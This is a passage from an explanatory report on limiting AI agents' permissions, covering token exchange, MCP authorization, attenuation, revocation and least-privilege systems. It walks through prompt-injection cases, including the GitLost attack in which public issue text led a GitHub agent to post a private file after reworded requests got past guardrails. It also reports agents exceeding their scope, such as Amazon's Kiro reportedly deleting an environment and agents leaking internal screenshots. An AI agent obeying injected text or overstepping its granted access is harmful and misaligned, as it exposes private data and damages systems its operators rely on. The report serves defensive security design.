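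A request with only a subject token produces impersonation, because the new token names Ben alone. AWS's Salesforce example is of this kind.

The standard has a trap for anyone who wants a single token for a whole task. If a request lists several services and several scopes, it asks for every scope at every service. Suppose Ana's agent needs to write in web-app and read payroll. One request for both would cover:

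{web-app, payroll} × {read, write}

This includes writing to payroll, which nobody wanted. The agent should request two tokens instead.

The authorization server also needs to authenticate the client making the exchange. Jones and colleagues warn that otherwise anyone with a stolen token can exchange it for others. Ben's original token can include a "may_act" field that names the party allowed to act for him, and the server can refuse everyone else.

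### Why a service must refuse other services' tokens

An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data to agents. Suppose Ana's agent uses one MCP server for her calendar and another for payroll, and the payroll server accepts any valid token with Ana's name. Anyone who runs or breaks into the calendar server could use the token the agent sends there to read payroll.

MCP prevents this by tying each token to one server. The agent's software must name the server when it requests a token, and the server must reject any token not issued for it. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also forbids a server from passing on the token it received. If the payroll server calls the company's bank, it needs a separate token from the bank's authorization server.

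Forwarding the token would cause problems even if every server were honest. According to Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*, the bank might assume that the payroll server had already checked the token when nobody had. The bank's logs could also show the request as coming from the wrong party, and limits that depend on the caller might not apply.

A similar rule covers the IDs that servers use to track unfinished work. MCP has no sessions of its own, so a server that is halfway through a report for Ana gives her agent an ID, which the agent sends back as an ordinary tool argument. The model therefore handles the ID and could reveal it. If Ben obtained it, a server that checked nothing else would let him continue Ana's report. Servers must not treat the ID as proof of identity, and they should store it with the user named in the verified token.

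These rules do not cover every MCP server. Authorization is optional in MCP, and servers that run on the user's computer and communicate directly with the agent's software get their credentials from the surrounding system instead. Practice also lags well behind the specification. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) examined 7,973 live servers and found that over 40% offered tools without authentication. Some of those may serve only public data, but the study also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one authentication flaw in every one.

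### A proxy that many applications share

Some MCP servers are proxies, which connect many applications to one outside service. The service often identifies the proxy by a single client ID, whichever application is using it, so the proxy can become a confused deputy.

Suppose Ben uses an application that reaches a project tracker through a proxy. He approves the proxy's access when the tracker prompts him, and his browser stores a record of this. Later, someone else registers an application with the same proxy and gets Ben to open a link that starts a new authorization. The tracker receives the same client ID and the stored approval, so it doesn't prompt him again. The proxy then gives the new application access to Ben's projects, although he approved the proxy only for the first application.

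Nothing here checks whether Ben approved this particular application. Only the proxy can do so, because the tracker can't distinguish between the applications. MCP therefore requires such a proxy to record which applications each user has approved and to ask for approval before it contacts the outside service. The approval request must name the application, the access it requests and the address that will receive the token. AWS's external IDs solve a similar problem for firms that serve many customers.

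The fault depends on letting applications register themselves automatically. MCP deprecated that method in July 2026 but kept it for compatibility, so proxies that support it still need the check.

### When the company's identity provider decides

In ordinary OAuth, each employee approves each connection. An employer may have dozens of services, and Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* points out that when someone leaves, the company has to revoke their access at every one. This MCP extension moves the decision to the company's identity provider, the system that employees log in with. It uses a method called Cross App Access, which Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026), in *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*, set out as a draft standard:

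1. Ben logs in to the agent's application through the identity provider.
2. The application asks the identity provider for a grant to use the file service on his behalf.
3. The identity provider applies rules that an administrator has written. It can refuse, or allow fewer scopes than the application requested.
4. The application presents the grant to the file service's authorization server, which checks that the grant is meant for it and for this application.
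5. That server applies its own policy and issues an access token.

Ben doesn't see an approval page for each service. This suits a company, which has more reason than Ben to decide what an agent may do with company files, but it gives him fewer chances to notice an odd request.

The design directly reuses one kind of existing record, the identity provider's rules about who may use each service. If those rules already let only the leads group use a separate payroll service, the same group can determine whose agents may reach it. But the grant is coarse. MCP's developer documentation, *Identity assertion*, describes it as a statement that this user, through this client, may reach this server. The identity provider would let Ben's agent into the file service that holds both payroll and his project notes, and the file service would have to keep the agent out of payroll.

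The draft also identifies only the application, not the agent inside it. Parecki and colleagues leave the handling of actor tokens to future extensions, so if an application runs twenty agents with different duties, the file service may be unable to distinguish between them.

Adoption has been quick for a draft. In June, Okta (2026), which sells identity software and leads the protocol, announced its support for an Anthropic beta program. Companies in the program, including Ramp and HubSpot, used the method to govern Claude's access to services such as Asana, Figma and Linear. According to WorkOS, the MCP extension is now stable and the feature is generally available in Claude, with Slack and Notion among the added services. In August, Okta made Cross App Access part of its ordinary login product. Its November updates, described in *Product Innovation*, extended the method to outside MCP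 servers. Okta also lets a company's internal MCP servers exchange tokens at each further step, so every action stays tied to a particular person.

### Narrowing authority along a chain

Many agents now hand parts of a task to other agents. Usually, a user instructs an orchestrator agent, which plans the work and assigns parts of it to sub-agents that call tools. Surapani and colleagues note that each sub-agent may have its own memory, hidden instructions and credentials, all of which can cause its authority to drift from what the user granted.

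Attenuation is the rule that each further delegation may narrow authority and never widen it. If A₀ is what Ana may do, and A₁, A₂ and A₃ are what she and the agents pass down the chain, then

A₀ ⊇ A₁ ⊇ A₂ ⊇ A₃

For Ana's bug fix, the chain might be:

| | Who or what | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| A₀ | Ana | read and open issues, write, merge, read payroll |
| A₁ | orchestrator | read issues, write to one new branch |
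| A₂ | sub-agent that studies the report | read issues |
| A₃ | tool call | read Cy's issue |

If Cy's text takes over the sub-agent, the sub-agent still can't write code or open payroll. It can send the orchestrator a misleading account of the bug, though, because attenuation limits an agent's actions but not the content of its reports.

A company can enforce the rule by having an authorization server issue a narrower token at each step. It can also use macaroons, a token format from 2014 that lets any holder add a restriction without contacting the issuer. The issuer signs the original token t with a secret key k, using a function called HMAC that nobody can run backwards. Each restriction r is then signed using the previous signature as the key:

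s₀ = HMAC(k, t), s₁ = HMAC(s₀, r₁), s₂ = HMAC(s₁, r₂)

The orchestrator adds "read issues only" as r₁ and passes on s₁ but not s₀. The sub-agent can add a further restriction, but to remove r₁ it would need s₀, which it can't recover from s₁. The issuer knows k, so it can recompute the whole series and check it.

The mathematics guarantees that authority doesn't grow, but not that the chosen restriction is sensible. In some of the systems that Zhou and Zhang review, a model chooses the restriction by matching the wording of the task to the available scopes.

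### When a weaker agent asks a stronger one

Attenuation limits the authority that one agent gives another, but it helps less when the second agent already has authority of its own. Suppose the company splits its agent into a coding agent that may write in web-app and a finance agent that may read payroll. Ana asks the coding agent to fix Cy's bug, and text in the issue leads the coding agent to ask the finance agent for everyone's salary. The search agent in the SEAgent case study got the front door opened in the same way.

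If the request is an ordinary message, the finance agent starts a new task under its own account. The payroll service receives neither Ana's name nor the coding agent's limits, so it opens the folder. It would open it for Ben too. The company separated the agents so that the one reading public issues couldn't reach salaries, but that agent can now reach them by sending the finance agent a message.

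Token exchange fixes only half of this. Suppose the coding agent sends its token with the request, and the finance agent exchanges it for one that payroll accepts. The new token names Ana as the subject and the finance agent as the actor, with the coding agent nested inside as an earlier actor. If Ben had started the task, the token would name him instead, and payroll would now refuse the request. But Ana and the finance agent may both read payroll, so the request succeeds even though the coding agent may not. In the token exchange standard, Jones and colleagues specify that earlier actors are "informational only" and must play no part in the access decision. Java's stack search, by contrast, refused a request if any waiting caller lacked the permission.

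There is a good reason for ignoring earlier actors. A company's public website may need to ask a billing service for a customer's total, although nobody wants the website to have direct access to the billing records. If every caller in the chain needed the final permission, administrators would have to hand out powerful permissions to weak programs, which is worse. The original limit therefore has to travel some other way, and the natural place is the scope:

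| What the payroll service receives and checks | Ben asks | Cy's text steers Ana's task |
|---|---|---|
| The finance agent's own credentials | opens payroll | opens payroll |
| An exchanged token with the user and the current actor | refuses | opens payroll |
| The same token, limited to the scope of the original task | refuses | refuses |

The last row works only if the authorization server never issues a wider scope than the one it received. The standard leaves that to local policy. The server also has to translate scopes between services, since "write in web-app" has no equivalent in payroll. The safe translation is to grant no access, and a person would have to approve any legitimate request for salary data.

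Work on a common method has started. A draft submitted to the IETF, the body that maintains OAuth, notes that token exchange doesn't define how to preserve and validate a delegation path over several exchanges. It proposes six formats, which differ in how much of the path they reveal and whether a service can verify it. McGuinness (2026) similarly argues in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that OAuth has no consistent way to represent delegated actors.

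Inside one company, an administrator can require every agent to pass the limit on, but this changes when the finance agent belongs to a supplier. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) sort deployments by how much governance the interacting agents share. They find that an organization has fewer controls available as that shared governance weakens. The company can still refuse to send a supplier's agent any token broader than the task needs.

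### "Delegation Without Trust"

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, combine most of these ideas in one design. They work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles, and they have not released the code they tested. They assume that an attacker may control everything a model produces, and a system passes their test only if the agent still can't exceed the authority someone delegated to it.

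By default, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, three popular toolkits for building agents, met none of the paper's eight requirements, which include narrowing authority at each step, revocation, and checks made outside the model. Their developers don't claim that they are authorization systems, so this result is less damning than it sounds. MCP did somewhat better because it ties tokens to servers, but it has no rule for narrowing authority between agents. The paper rates revocation in MCP as partly covered in one table and absent in another.

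Their own design is a broker, a program of about 160 lines that stands between agents and tools:

1. Each agent proves its identity with a credential tied to the running program.
2. The user's approval becomes a token.
3. When one agent delegates to another, the broker issues a new token that is narrower, expires soon and works only for the receiving agent.
4. Every tool call goes through the broker, which checks the token and records the chain of delegation.
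5. If someone revokes a token, the broker also rejects every token derived from it.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Four threats, including token theft and a compromised sub-agent | all succeeded against a default system, none against the broker |
| Eleven attacks on the broker's own design | none succeeded |
| 200,000 forged or altered tokens | the broker accepted none |
| Actions open to a compromised sub-agent, over 2,000 random scenarios | 1.5 on average with the broker, 8,100 with one shared token |
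| Time to check a call | 2.6 millionths of a second |
| Time to issue a narrower token | 5.4 millionths of a second |

The most striking comparison, 1.5 actions against 8,100, mostly follows from the setup, because the sub-agents received tasks of one or two actions and the alternative was a token that allowed everything in the simulated company. Dantuluri and Sundi say the ratio matters less than the fact that reach stays constant as the company grows. The timings are for a small program on a laptop. A broker on a company network would add delays for each message, but these would probably still be short compared with a model's response time.

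The result for confused deputies needs more caution because the broker represents an action as a tool and a resource. It can stop an agent with a web-app token from opening payroll but not from removing the login check in web-app. The tests also used scripted actions instead of a live model, and Dantuluri and Sundi don't report a case in which the stronger agent has a grant of its own. A finance agent with both its own token and the coding agent's narrower one would, like Hardy's compiler, have two sources of authority to choose between. The software around the finance agent should make that choice by opening a separate session for each incoming request and supplying only the token that came with the request.

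A central broker is also an attractive target, because anyone who obtains its secret key can create any token. Hartman describes how attackers in March 2026 compromised LiteLLM, a gateway that stores companies' keys for many AI services, and collected credentials affecting an estimated 500,000 corporate identities. For this reason, his proposed broker has two parts. One approves requests but has no credentials, and the other issues credentials only with a signed approval from the first, so an attacker would have to break into both.

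### Stopping a task that is already running

Suppose Ana leaves the leads group while her agents are working, or stays in the group but cancels the task. These events need different checks:

| | Service looks up Ana's current rights | Service relies on the token until it expires |
|---|---|---|
| Ana loses access to payroll | the next request fails | requests succeed until the token expires |
| Ana cancels the task | requests still succeed | requests succeed until the token expires |

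A live permission check handles the first event but not the second, because Ana is still allowed to read payroll. Cancelling a task has to create a separate record that the enforcement point checks.

Stopping the orchestrator isn't enough either. Zhou and Zhang point out that a sub-agent can continue after its parent changes the plan. If the sub-agent has its own token, nothing in the standard revokes it. Jones and colleagues describe a token exchange as a one-time event that creates no close link between the old token and the new one, and they let each implementation decide whether revocation carries over. The broker in *Delegation Without Trust* does link the tokens, but it has to observe every call.

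Short lifetimes are the usual substitute, and they can add up. An agent may exchange a token just before it expires and receive one with a full new lifetime. If the tokens in a chain last L₁ to Lₙ, the last could remain valid for almost

L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ

after the first was issued. With three tokens of 30 minutes each, a sub-agent could still be working an hour after Ana's original approval ran out. The authorization server can prevent this by never letting a new token outlast the one it came from.

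Cross App Access has a similar gap. In Parecki and colleagues' examples, the identity provider's grant lasts five minutes, but the access token the service issues in return lasts 24 hours. If an employee left in the morning, the identity provider would refuse any new grant at once, but an agent with a token from that morning might keep working until the next day. The draft discourages services from issuing refresh tokens, which would let the agent renew its access without going back to the identity provider, so the company regains control when the access token expires. For something like payroll, the company should ask the service for much shorter-lived tokens or confirm that the service checks whether the account is still active.

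Some actions can still take effect after a cancellation because they no longer need a token. The agent might have queued an email with salary figures before Ana cancelled, and the mail system will send it under its own authority. The check should therefore happen both when the agent queues the message and when the mail system sends it. Retrying a payment after the cancellation is also risky. If the first request got no reply, the agent can't tell whether the payment went through, and may pay twice.

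Cancelling can also leave work half finished. A sub-agent moving files between folders may have copied some and deleted others, and cutting off its access then could do more harm than letting it finish the step. The company can give the sub-agent a few seconds and a narrow token to clean up, while refusing it any new work. Ana should then check what the agents finished before she stopped them, since revoking a token doesn't remove a branch that the coding agent has already pushed.

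## Unused permissions and how to narrow what an agent inherits

Ana has more permissions than she uses, so a token that passes her authority down a chain of agents can give each agent too much, even if it never adds permissions along the way. If an agent's account has the same permissions as Ana, the intersection rule keeps them all. The designs so far limit agents to the requester's rights, but many employees have very broad rights.

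Companies have mostly been able to tolerate unused permissions in people because even an employee with access to ten thousand documents has limited time and a job to lose. Graham Neray, who runs Oso, a company that sells permission software for agents, argues in Oso's *The 96% Blind Spot* (2026) that companies can no longer tolerate them now that they use agents.

### How much access goes unused

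Workers used only 4% of their application permissions over 90 days, according to Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026). Oso and Cyera, a data security company, examined 3.6 billion permissions belonging to 2.4 million workers. Both companies sell products that address unused permissions, but the figure comes from production data, not a questionnaire.

Many of the unused 96% of permissions belong to people who never opened the application. Cyera's *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* (2026) reports that in most applications only 4 in 100 workers did anything during the 90 days. Those who did used 17% of their permissions. A company can close an account that nobody uses. For Ana's agent, the 17% is the better guide, because she does work in the systems it would inherit access to.

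Oso counts a permission as used if the worker exercises it even once, so someone who can read 1,000 documents and reads one has used that permission. The figure therefore leaves out excess access to individual records. The study measured that separately and found that workers opened 9% of the sensitive data they could reach. On the other hand, 90 days is too short to include a job that someone does once a year, so some of the "unused" permissions are necessary.

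The sample consists of companies that already pay for tools to manage access. Oso thinks the average company is worse, which is plausible but unmeasured. The study also covers only what people did, so Oso's prediction that agents "will exercise every capability available to them" goes well beyond the evidence. An agent fixing a typo, for example, has no reason to export the customer list. Unused permissions are still worth removing, because a mistake or some text from Cy could lead the agent to use one, and most people would never notice its removal.

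### Surveys of agents exceeding their scope

The evidence on how often agents misuse their access is weaker. For a 2026 report, *Agents Without Guardrails*, the research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) surveyed 202 IT and security leaders at organizations with at least 1,000 employees. EMA prepared the report for Cequence Security, which sells protection for agents. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*, 29% reported an incident with a measurable impact, and another 36% had caught a near miss. Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* adds that 94% were confident their agents had no more access than they needed, although only 33% gave agents least-privilege access.

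The 65% combines agents that acted outside their "intended scope" with agents that acted outside their "authorized access", as TechInformed describes the question. Agents in the first group may have had permission for everything they did, so the two problems need different fixes. The figure also counts organizations, so a company with one incident among a thousand agents counts the same as a company with an incident every day.

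In another survey, by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, only 8% of respondents said their agents never exceed their intended permissions. Just 16% were highly confident that they could detect threats specific to agents, so many of the others may have been guessing. Claw Times, a small news site, reports that the survey covered 445 professionals and was sponsored by Zenity, which sells governance software. These surveys are good evidence that security staff are worried and that narrow permissions are uncommon, but they don't establish how often agents go wrong.

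### An outage at Amazon

In December 2025, AWS's Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, had an outage. The Financial Times (FT), citing people familiar with the matter, reported that engineers had let Amazon's AI coding tool, Kiro, make changes. According to a Reuters account in The Standard, the FT's sources said the tool decided to "delete and recreate the environment", which interrupted the service for 13 hours.

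Amazon disputes much of this. It confirms that Cost Explorer was interrupted in one of its 39 regions, but it blames user error in the form of a misconfigured role and says any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It calls the event extremely limited and denies the newspaper's claim of a second one. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* also reports Amazon's statement that Kiro asks for authorization by default, but the engineer involved had "broader permissions than expected".

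The claim about the deletion comes from anonymous sources, but Amazon itself confirms the excessive permissions. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have caused the outage, so checking the engineer's permissions would not have prevented it, because the systems accepted them as valid. According to The Decoder, the Financial Times also reported that AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the operator, with the same permissions, and that the engineers didn't need a second person's approval. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access.

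### Policies generated from usage logs

The simplest way to narrow an agent's permissions is to remove those it doesn't use. AWS recommends IAM Access Analyzer, which reads a role's activity logs and drafts a policy that covers only the actions the role has taken. AWS also recommends repeating the review every quarter. Removing unused permissions reduces P(a), the agent's own permissions in the formula P(u) ∩ P(a) ∩ S, for every task at once.

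If an agent needs a rarely used permission that was removed, its task fails and someone has to restore the permission. AWS warns against restoring permissions after every access error without checking whether the request was legitimate, because the extra permissions accumulate and nobody revokes them.

A log also records what an agent did, which may differ from what it should have done. If Cy's text once led the agent into a folder it had no reason to open, the draft policy could make that access permanent. Someone should therefore read the draft before applying it.

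In the worked example, the logs would hardly help, because the agent uses both web-app and payroll and so would keep access to both for every task. Separating them requires a task scope, S. Three research systems take different approaches to producing one.

### Permissions for a proposed plan

Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, calculate an agent's permissions from its plan:

1. MiniScope reads each service's public documentation to find out which OAuth scopes allow which operations.
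2. The agent submits a plan that lists the operations it wants to perform.
3. A solver finds the cheapest set of scopes that covers the plan.
4. If the agent lacks any of these scopes, the user can allow them once, for the session or always, or refuse.
5. Software outside the model checks every call and keeps the user's real credentials away from the agent.

In step 3, the solver chooses a set of scopes X to

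minimize the sum of cost(s) over all s in X, so that some scope in X allows each operation in the plan

The fewer operations a scope allows, the better. The choice isn't obvious, because services often accept several scopes for the same operation. Google Calendar does this for 24 of its 37 operations.

Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on artificial requests for ten real applications, including Gmail and Slack. When they asked language models to choose the scopes instead of the solver, proprietary models such as GPT-5 found the least permissive sufficient set 70–83% of the time, and open models 20–34% of the time. Newer models would probably do better, but the solver already finds the exact answer. Together, the solver and the checks on each call add only 1–6% to the running time.

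They also applied the solver to the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to other services, and found six that requested more access than their tools needed. For example, ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes that allowed 50 operations when 32 would have been enough. The extra operations included changing and deleting emails, although the connector was advertised only for reading them.

The main drawback is that users must answer prompts. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, users had to confirm between 18% and 60% of requests, depending on how cautious they were. A user simulated by a language model had to give a quarter as many confirmations as under a system that asked about each operation separately. A user who always chooses "always allow" soon stops seeing prompts, but the agent then permanently keeps every permission it has requested. The evaluation measured the size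 of the permissions, the delay and the number of prompts, but not whether agents still finished their tasks.

Counting operations is a crude measure of danger, because a scope that allows only deletion would score as less dangerous than one that allows five harmless kinds of reading. Developers can substitute their own scores, but some choices have no clear answer. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether the best solution is unique. One set of scopes might let an agent read every calendar while another lets it edit only one, and a company could reasonably prefer either.

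A more basic problem is that the solver takes the agent's plan as given. Zhou and Zhang point out that even a perfect solver grants too much access if the plan is needlessly intrusive, as when the assistant in their report example uses a hosted service it doesn't need.

### Mapping operations to resources

With an ordinary OAuth scope, permission to read a calendar covers every month. Sharma and Grossman (2026), in *AC4A*, make permissions more specific by pairing an action with a resource, such as "read" with "June 2026". The application's developer writes a function that works out which permissions each call needs from its arguments. AC4A subtracts the permissions the user has granted and allows the call only if nothing remains:

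needed − granted = ∅

An agent with permission to read Ana's calendar for June can check whether she is free on June 29. It can't look at July, and it can't add a meeting on June 29 because that requires "create" permission.

The same permissions apply to agents that use a web browser. AC4A hides the parts of a page that the agent isn't allowed to see or click. But any part that no rule mentions stays visible, so a gap in the rules exposes information.

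Sharma and Grossman demonstrated AC4A on a tic-tac-toe game and a flight booking that involved Outlook Calendar, Expedia and a payment wallet. The checks worked as intended, but two demonstrations don't provide a success rate. In the browser version of the flight booking, the user had to grant four permissions: to read the calendar, read the flights, book the chosen flight and read the credit card. AC4A's "YOLO" mode avoids these interruptions by letting a language model grant any missing permissions. Sharma and Grossman say this mode isn't secure, since prompt injection could manipulate that model too.

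The AC4A paper describes the upkeep of mappings as the system's most significant practical limitation. Its mapping for Outlook Calendar was written without Microsoft's help, and a change to the web page could break it. A mistake in a mapping can block legitimate work or allow access that nobody approved. The approach therefore suits software that a company writes itself. The developers of an in-house payroll application, for instance, could write the mapping so that a question about engineering salaries requires access only to the engineering records. Because the mapping covers operations and not people, the company could keep using its existing access controls to decide who may read those records.

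### Rules on tool arguments

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, restrict the arguments that an agent passes to its tools. A rule might let it send a Slack message only to Alice. A language model writes the first set of rules from the user's request, before the agent has read anything else. As the agent works, the model proposes changes based on what the tools return. A separate program, called a solver, then compares the old rules P with the proposed rules P′. If A(P) is the set of calls that P allows, the change takes effect automatically only when

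A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Any other change needs approval. For Ana's bug fix, the first rules could let the agent read Cy's issue and write to one branch. If text in the issue led the model to add access to payroll, the solver would flag the change as an expansion and hold it for Ana's approval. The solver would not stop the agent from removing the login check, because that would require no additional access.

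On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On Agent Security Bench, another set of attack tests, Progent cut the success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Agents completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. Most of the tests used GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

In these tests, Progent approved every expansion automatically, to represent a careless user. The approval requirement therefore contributed nothing to the low attack rates, which show how well GPT-4o wrote the rules. Shi and colleagues also compared other settings on AgentDojo. With the initial rules kept fixed, 2.5% of attacks succeeded. No attacks succeeded when a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion, but Shi and colleagues assumed that this person was alert to security risks.

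Only 6% of proposed changes were expansions, which suggests that approvals could be rare. The figure doesn't show how many prompts each task would need, because one task can involve many changes. The AgentDojo setup also allowed non-sensitive reading tools from the start, so agents didn't have to ask for those.

Surapani and colleagues argue that researchers should judge systems like these on false denials, user burden and delay as well as on the attacks they prevent. On these criteria, Progent has the best evidence on security and ordinary work, and MiniScope has the best evidence on prompts and delay. AC4A has the most precise permissions but no measurements on any of these criteria.

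### Expiring grants and human approval

A permission that an agent needs for one step can be excessive by the next. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorizing each call correctly from maintaining least privilege over the life of a grant. AC4A illustrates the difference, because its permissions last until someone removes them. If Ana lets an agent change her calendar for June 29 so that it can move a meeting, the agent can later delete a different meeting on that date, because the deletion passes the same check.

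Permissions that expire after one use would prevent this, but an agent often has to correct its own work, and each correction would need another grant. Overlapping permissions are also a problem, because revoking access to October achieves nothing if the agent still has access to the whole year.

MiniScope discards most permissions at the end of a session, but during the session they only accumulate, because the solver keeps the earlier scopes when the plan changes. If Ana asks about salaries in the morning and has the agent fix Cy's bug that afternoon in the same session, the agent still has access to payroll when it reads the issue. Permissions should therefore expire when the task ends. A time limit, such as the short sessions AWS recommends, is a useful backup in case nobody marks the task as finished.

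Human approval depends on people reading what they approve, which is hard to expect of someone prompted for every second request. Companies are also moving away from it. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in which 70% said they let AI take actions that would have required human approval a year earlier. When asked for their two main controls on AI, only a quarter chose defining what an agent may do, the least common answer. Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio told Zorz that organizations plan to restrict an agent once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes".

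Approvals are best saved for new permissions and actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting a production environment. Zhou and Zhang suggest reusing an approval while its conditions still hold, and showing the user whether a less intrusive alternative exists. An approval should widen only the task scope, not the permissions of the person who gives it.

### When the agent has to explore first

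Narrowing an agent's permissions assumes that someone can work out in advance which ones a task needs, but an agent fixing a bug may find that the cause is in a second repository. The task fails if the company grants too little access, but granting enough for every possibility means the agent again inherits nearly everything.

Zhou and Zhang propose staged authorization. The agent first gets permission for limited exploration, then looks for an adequate plan π whose permissions A(π) fit within its current grant G:

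A(π) ⊆ G

If it finds none, it asks for a specific expansion. For Ana's bug fix, the stages could be:

| Stage | What the agent may do | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Explore | read Cy's issue and the code in web-app | granted at the start |
| Fix | write to one new branch | granted at the start |
| Expand | read a second repository that contains the cause | Ana, when the agent asks |

This answers the objection well for most coding work. Reading web-app is harmless because the repository is public, and Ana can judge a request to read one more repository.

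Narrowing an agent's permissions works less well if the agent asks for more than it needs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time. The paper argues that agents should consider privilege while they plan, instead of discovering a limit when a call fails. That might reduce unnecessary requests, but it wouldn't replace an enforcement point.

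Approvals that are reasonable individually can also be dangerous together. Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* proposes a maximum set of permissions for each role, a narrower set for each task and a list of forbidden combinations. The company could use such a list to keep any task from both reading payroll and posting in public issues, even if Ana approved the two requests separately.

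Exploration can itself cause harm with payroll data, because an agent that opens every salary file to find the relevant one reads files it didn't need. Most of the violations in Zhao and Lin's test were premature reads of this kind. The company could limit the first stage to file names or a description of what each folder contains. If those don't identify the right file, Ana has to choose it.

Staged grants also don't show why an agent is requesting more access. Shi and colleagues note that legitimate reasons and hostile instructions both reach the agent through its tool results. Their solver can establish that a request is an expansion, but Ana has to decide whether the bug requires it, and she may have less information about the bug than the agent has. Seeing which text prompted the request would help her, especially if Cy wrote it.

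Nobody is available to approve requests for more access during a nightly run. If the agent approves its own requests, the stages no longer limit it. It should do what it can with the permissions it was first granted and leave the request for Ana to consider in the morning.

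## Content that crosses permission boundaries

An agent whose grants match its task exactly can still publish something it shouldn't. Suppose the company keeps payroll in a private GitHub repository. Ana asks the agent to read it for a cost estimate and then answer a question in one of web-app's public issues. Ana and the agent both have permission to do each step, so the intersection rule allows them. But if the agent includes a salary in its answer, Cy can read it.

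GitHub roles determine who may read payroll and who may comment in web-app, but they can't express a rule that the contents of payroll must stay out of web-app. As Zhou and Zhang note, permission to read something need not include permission to send it on. Companies mostly rely on employees' good sense to observe that distinction.

Agents can leak internal content even when nobody is trying to trick them. In September 2026, Glow's *PixelLeak* reported that coding agents working for developers at over 300 organizations had posted more than 13,000 internal images publicly on GitHub. Developers often ask an agent to summarize their changes, attach screenshots and submit the work for review. *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the images included billing records. The developers could see those screens and could post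 on GitHub, so a check of their permissions would have found nothing wrong.

### GitLost

An attacker can cause the same kind of leak on purpose. On July 6, 2026, Levi, in *GitLost*, showed that text in a public issue could make an agent publish a file from a private repository. Sasi Levi leads research at Noma Labs, part of the company Noma Security. The test used GitHub Agentic Workflows, the system with role checks and safe outputs, and a workflow with these settings:

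| Setting | What it allowed |
|---|---|
| Trigger | a run whenever someone assigns an issue |
| Input | the issue's title and text |
| Reading | other repositories in the organization, including private ones |
| Writing | one comment on the issue |

The issue looked like a routine note from a sales executive, but it included a question about a file in a private repository. The agent fetched the file and posted it in a comment that anyone could read. The file held only a heading and a line of text, but the agent could have copied anything its token let it read.

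This workflow started only when someone assigned an issue, which an outsider can't normally do, so Levi's claim that an attacker needs only to open an issue and wait is slightly too strong. In Levi's account, a GitHub automation assigned the issue, while MCP Directory's *GitLost* reports that the researchers assigned it themselves. The role check doesn't help once a colleague or an automated rule assigns the issue, and plenty of teams assign outsiders' bug reports every day.

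GitHub had guardrails against this kind of request, but they failed when the wording changed slightly. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) describes a model that refused the original request and accepted the reworded one. MCP Directory instead attributes the failure to the separate job that scans an agent's output. In either case, the defense depended on how a model interpreted the text.

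The more interesting failure is in the ordinary software. The agent reached GitHub through a gateway, a program that holds the credentials and checks each tool call. In the test's configuration, which MCP Directory published, a reading guard limited which repositories the agent could open, and a writing guard allowed a single comment but accepted any content in it.

According to GitHub's *gh-aw-mcpg*, the gateway's documentation, the writing guard accepts content from a list of source repositories derived from the reading guard's settings. If the agent may read one private repository, the writing guard accepts content from it. If the agent may read all of them, the guard accepts everything. Such a list can catch content from a repository the agent had no right to open, but it can't catch the leak in GitLost because it doesn't include who will read the comment. The missing check was a comparison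 of who could read the private file with who could read the public issue.

In its March 2026 threat model, GitHub had already listed public issues, pull requests and comments as places where a misled agent might put secrets. It responded mainly by isolating the agent from the network and from credentials, but that does little to stop a leak through a comment that the workflow permits.

### Flaw or misconfiguration?

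SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection* treated GitLost as a defect in GitHub's product, while Expert Insights put "misconfigured" in its headline. Developers argued about it on Noma's own test issue. MCP Directory reports that several objected that the researchers had created a token with access to private repositories, given it to an agent that reads public issues, and blamed GitHub for the result. Another developer, on the forum Hacker News, compared the setup to running an ordinary automated job with access to secrets on strangers' pull requests.

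The critics are right about the token. According to GitHub's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a workflow can't read other repositories by default, and an owner has to configure a token to allow it. Since June 2026, workflows can run on GitHub Actions' built-in token, according to GitHub's *Agentic workflows no longer need a personal access token* (2026), so owners no longer need a personal token just to run one, and adding a broad one is their choice.

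MCP Directory replies that any demonstration has to create the conditions it needs, and that it is more useful to ask how many organizations have a similar setup. It guesses that more do than have checked. Nobody has counted, but the guess is plausible because one credential for a whole organization is much more convenient than one for each repository.

Both sides are partly right about whether this was a misconfiguration. The researchers chose to let the agent read private repositories, and an organization might do the same for good reasons, such as letting the agent trace a bug into a private library. That doesn't mean it agrees to publish the library. The configuration let an owner set what the agent could read and which kind of comment it could post, but the writing guard couldn't distinguish a public destination from a private one. It would be unfair to call that only a misconfiguration,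 since even a more careful owner who needed the agent both to read private repositories and to post comments had no setting there that separated the two permissions.

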